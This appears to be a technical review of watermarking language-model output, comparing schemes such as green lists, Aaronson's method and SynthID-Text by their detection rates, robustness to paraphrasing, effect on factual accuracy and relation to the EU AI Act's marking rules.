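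The detector recalculates u for each token and adds up −ln(1 − u) to get a score. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text. In marked text it is 1.5 if the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, but only 1.08 if one token has a 98% probability. The expected score is four standard deviations above that of unmarked text after about 64 tokens in the first case and 2,300 in the second. Aaronson's scheme needs less text than the green list in these examples, but predictability increases the amount needed by about the same factor for both.

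Google's SynthID-Text instead uses a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher secret score wins, and the winners go on to another round with new scores. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has deployed the method in Gemini.

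Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, show that a single round has an expected green share of

3/4 − Σp²/4

The two candidates are the same token with probability Σp², in which case that token is green half the time, as in ordinary text. If they differ, at least one is green three quarters of the time. The expected green share is therefore 3/4 − Σp²/4, which is 62.5% for two equally likely tokens and 51% for a 98/2 split.

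SynthID-Text makes up for the weak signal per round by using many rounds, 30 in the reported experiments. But each round reduces the remaining choice of next words, which weakens the later rounds. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore made each round weaker. In 150-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the detection rate from 75% to 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

No distortion-free watermark can be detected reliably if the model is nearly certain of every token. A completely certain model writes the same text with or without the watermark. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) defines a text's watermark potential as 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. The paper proves that if texts typically have a potential close to zero, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any detector must add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing.

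### Tests on base and tuned models

In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) say that post-training can lower entropy, which weakens watermarks. Their experiments show how watermarks depend on entropy, but not how much entropy post-training removed, because they tested only instruction-tuned models.

An older comparison shows that watermarks work much better on some tuned models than on others. In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) had three tuned models write news articles, book reports and stories of up to 256 tokens. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, they call the results of the green-list method and Aaronson's scheme on Llama-2-7b-chat "abysmal". Both methods worked well on Phi-3-mini, and the results for Llama-3-8b-Instruct fell in between. Entropy followed the same order, lowest for Llama-2-7b-chat and highest for Phi-3-mini.

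The three models have different base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either. But Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini had both been through preference training, so such training doesn't always leave too little entropy for a watermark.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *WatME*, come closer to a direct test. They watermarked text from the base model Llama 2 7B and from Vicuna v1.5 7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The models solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answered questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and wrote web text (C4). The table gives the AUROC for detecting the watermark. The Gumbel watermark selects tokens similarly to Aaronson's scheme.

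| Task | Green list, Llama 2 | Green list, Vicuna | Gumbel, Llama 2 | Gumbel, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| C4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The green-list watermark became harder to detect on the two question-answering tasks, but detection hardly changed on web text. Vicuna's answers also had clearly lower entropy than Llama 2's. Differences in answer length may account for some of the gap in detection, since shorter texts carry less signal.

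The watermark also did less damage to the tuned model. It halved Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, from 11.2% to 5.6%, but lowered Vicuna's only from 17.5% to 13.9%. This fits the same explanation. If a model is more certain of its next token, a fixed δ changes fewer of its tokens, so the watermark adds less signal and causes fewer mistakes.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* found a larger gap. Its method could detect text from the base model LLaMA-7B after 35 tokens, but it detected only about a quarter of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a tuned version. However, Alpaca answered user instructions while LLaMA continued existing text, so the type of task could explain much of the difference.

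Vicuna and Alpaca learned from example answers, without preference training, so the two comparisons suggest that SFT can weaken a watermark but don't measure what DPO or RLHF would add. A cleaner test would be to watermark the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model, using the same prompts and keys, and compare the average signal per token in texts of equal length.

Some of the lost entropy comes from identifiable patterns in a model's responses. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) describes a method for hiding longer messages in text, which worked less well when LLaMA-2-Chat answered questions from an online forum. The model consistently began by restating the question, which left few choices for the opening words.

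Tuned models can still carry a watermark, especially in long or open-ended answers. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the green-list test missed 6.5% of texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model and 10.4% of those from Phi-3-mini. But the false-positive rates were 5.9% and 10.1%, far too high to justify accusing anyone. In tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues, SynthID-Text detected 94% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's texts after 250 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

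### Adding an ordinary detector

When the watermark is weak, a provider can also look for the model's unintended fingerprint. Bahri and Wieting combined watermark scores with scores from several detectors. One was a classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, that they trained on unmarked answers from the model they wanted to detect and on answers from people and another model. They then used logistic regression to combine its score with the watermark score.

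Adding the RoBERTa classifier raised accuracy from 75% with the watermark alone to over 95% on the fifth of prompts where the model's answers had the least entropy. The next table covers all prompts and shows how accurately each method told 100-token answers by Gemma-7B-instruct from human answers to the same prompts.

| Watermark | Watermark alone | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 96.2% |
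| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| Aaronson | 90.4% | 98.3% |

The classifier alone was 82% to 86% accurate. With a δ of 0.5, combining it with the watermark raised accuracy by about ten points, although the watermark alone was not much better than guessing. A signal that weak can hardly explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from the logistic regression setting a better threshold for the classifier.

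The classifier worked about equally well at every level of entropy, so it helped most where the watermark was weakest. A likelihood-based detector did worse on the low-entropy prompts, as the watermark did. Binoculars, which also uses likelihoods, was 93% accurate by itself, slightly more accurate than Aaronson's watermark.

A provider can calculate a watermark test's false-positive rate in advance, but not a trained classifier's. Combining their results loses this guarantee, a drawback the accuracy figures don't show. The provider can keep the guarantee for some texts by running the watermark test first and using the classifier only when that test doesn't detect a watermark. In the experiments, 20% to 40% of texts usually didn't need the slower classifier. But the provider should report the two kinds of results separately, since only the watermark test has a known error rate.

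### How editing weakens the signal

Editing a watermarked text makes the colours of some tokens random again. If this happens to 30% of the tokens, the average z also falls by 30%. The text then stays above the detection threshold only if it began far above it. The table applies this calculation to 400-token texts with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Average z before editing | Average z after editing |
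|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 90% and 10% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 98% and 2% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The green list depends on the previous token, so replacing a word affects both its own colour and the next token's. Replacing 15% of the words can therefore be enough to make 30% of the colours random. Some schemes use more of the preceding text. Giboulot and Furon, for example, used a window of six tokens, so one changed word could disturb six scores.

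A very strong watermark can survive substantial editing. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 1,000-token text watermarked by banning red tokens has a z of about 32. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z is still 6.3. A tuned model's text watermarked with an ordinary δ has a much smaller margin for such edits.

Paraphrasing changes many more words. When Chen, Bian and colleagues had a Llama chat model paraphrase watermarked text from base Llama 2, the green-list AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on mathematics answers and from 0.92 to 0.53 on TruthfulQA. So even a base model's watermark may not survive paraphrasing in short answers. Bahri and Wieting used Gemini 1.5 Pro to paraphrase texts from a tuned model, which left watermark detection close to chance, while ordinary detectors were still about 70% to 80% accurate.

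As a remedy, Chen, Bian and colleagues divided each group of synonyms, such as "ocean" and "sea", between the green and red lists, so the model always had an acceptable green word. In the same paraphrasing test, this version's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.91 on mathematics and from 0.95 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

Another remedy is to use more computation. In WaterMax, Giboulot and Furon had the model write ten drafts of each short chunk of text and kept the one with the highest watermark score. A 16-token chunk can usually be written in several ways even if each token is fairly predictable. The method detected almost all texts from all three tuned models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, and was more robust to partial edits at low temperatures. But generating the benchmark's 296 texts took about 30 minutes instead of six. None of the schemes Giboulot and Furon tested survived translation into another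 language and back.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

Entropy-aware schemes avoid steering tokens that the model is nearly certain of. SWEET adds δ only where the next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, and its detector counts only those positions. A related scheme, EWD, marks every token but gives the high-entropy ones more weight in detection.

Ignoring predictable tokens removes noise from the test. Suppose a 400-token text has 200 positions with two equally likely tokens and 200 with a 98/2 split. With the settings above, counting every token gives an average z of about 4.4, while counting only the 200 evenly split positions gives about 5.4. If all 400 positions have a 98/2 split, selecting positions doesn't help because they are all equally predictable.

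The detector also has to identify which positions were uncertain. SWEET and EWD estimate this by running the original model, which is slow and requires the provider to share the model with any outside detector. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model to predict whether the next token's entropy is high or low, and tested it on programs written by StarCoder, a code model. The detection rates below are for false-positive rates under 5%.

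| Method (parameters needed for detection) | HumanEval, programs correct | HumanEval, detected | MBPP, programs correct | MBPP, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33% | n/a | 38% | n/a |
| Green list (none) | 25% | 65% | 24% | 72% |
| SWEET (15.5 billion) | 30% | 79% | 32% | 54% |
| Small predictor (130 million) | 29% | 79% | 30% | 53% |

The small predictor almost matched the full model. Both methods preserved more working programs than the ordinary green list did, but they detected fewer programs on MBPP. Skipping predictable tokens therefore doesn't always make a watermark easier to find.

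The gains may be even smaller for prose. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta studied watermarks that a language model adds by rewriting an existing text. Ignoring low-entropy tokens during detection helped only in some settings, where the typical gain never exceeded 20%. One difficulty is that the detector has only the rewritten text, so it can't reproduce the entropies the model had when the original was also part of its input.

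In the same study, larger models produced better rewrites but weaker watermarks. At a temperature of 1.4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 71% of programs working, and the test detected the watermark in 29% of those at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The 70-billion-parameter model kept 90% working, and the test detected the watermark in none of them. Gemma 3 models of every size had too little entropy for a strong watermark.

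### Watermarks that cause factual errors

When a model answering from a document gives one word a high probability, that word is often correct, so a watermark strong enough to change it can introduce mistakes. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passages that contained the answers to 1,000 questions. They adjusted each watermark until it reached a chosen detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, then compared the model's factual accuracy with and without it. The table shows the loss in accuracy in percentage points.

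| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected | 90% detected, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

SWEET did slightly worse than the ordinary green list, although it does not mark the most predictable tokens. This may be because it marks fewer positions, so it needs a stronger bias toward green tokens at each one to reach the same detection rate.

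Ye and colleagues identify two ways errors arise. The watermark may directly favour a wrong token, turning "May 12" into "May 21". It may also replace an earlier word harmlessly, such as "meeting" with "session", after which the model attends less to the relevant part of the document. To test the second explanation, they switched the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. Attention to the evidence still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became stronger. With the green list, the errors that remained after they protected the facts grew with the length of the answer, and were the main kind of error after about 70 tokens.

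Their corrections exempt names, dates, numbers and similar facts from the watermark, and increase the model's attention to those facts in the document. The corrections removed roughly 90% of the added errors at 90% detection, even with the watermark strengthened to restore the detection rate. They were less effective at 98% detection, where the green list still caused a 6.3-point drop. They also require a source document from which software can extract the facts, so they don't help when a model answers from memory.

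The accuracy losses for the distortion-free schemes are puzzling because, over many keys, such a scheme should produce each answer as often as the unmarked model does under the same sampling settings. The losses may come from reusing a key or from whatever the researchers adjusted to raise the detection rate. The advantage of these schemes over the green list is clearer than the exact size of their losses.

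### What the EU requires of text generators

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to give the output a machine-readable mark that identifies it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input.

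Under the Act, adopted in 2024, the duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, released in December 2025, called for several layers of marking on the grounds that no single technique is sufficient.

The Act does not specifically require watermarks, and its preamble also mentions metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. Metadata works poorly for text because it disappears when someone copies a paragraph into another document. A provider that logs outputs can search for a matching answer even if the model had only one plausible way to write it, but the provider must keep a record of what it generates for users, and a paraphrase may not match. For a one-sentence factual answer, a provider could reasonably argue that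 a reliable watermark isn't technically feasible. That argument is much weaker for a long story or essay, where even tuned models usually have enough plausible word choices for a reliable watermark.
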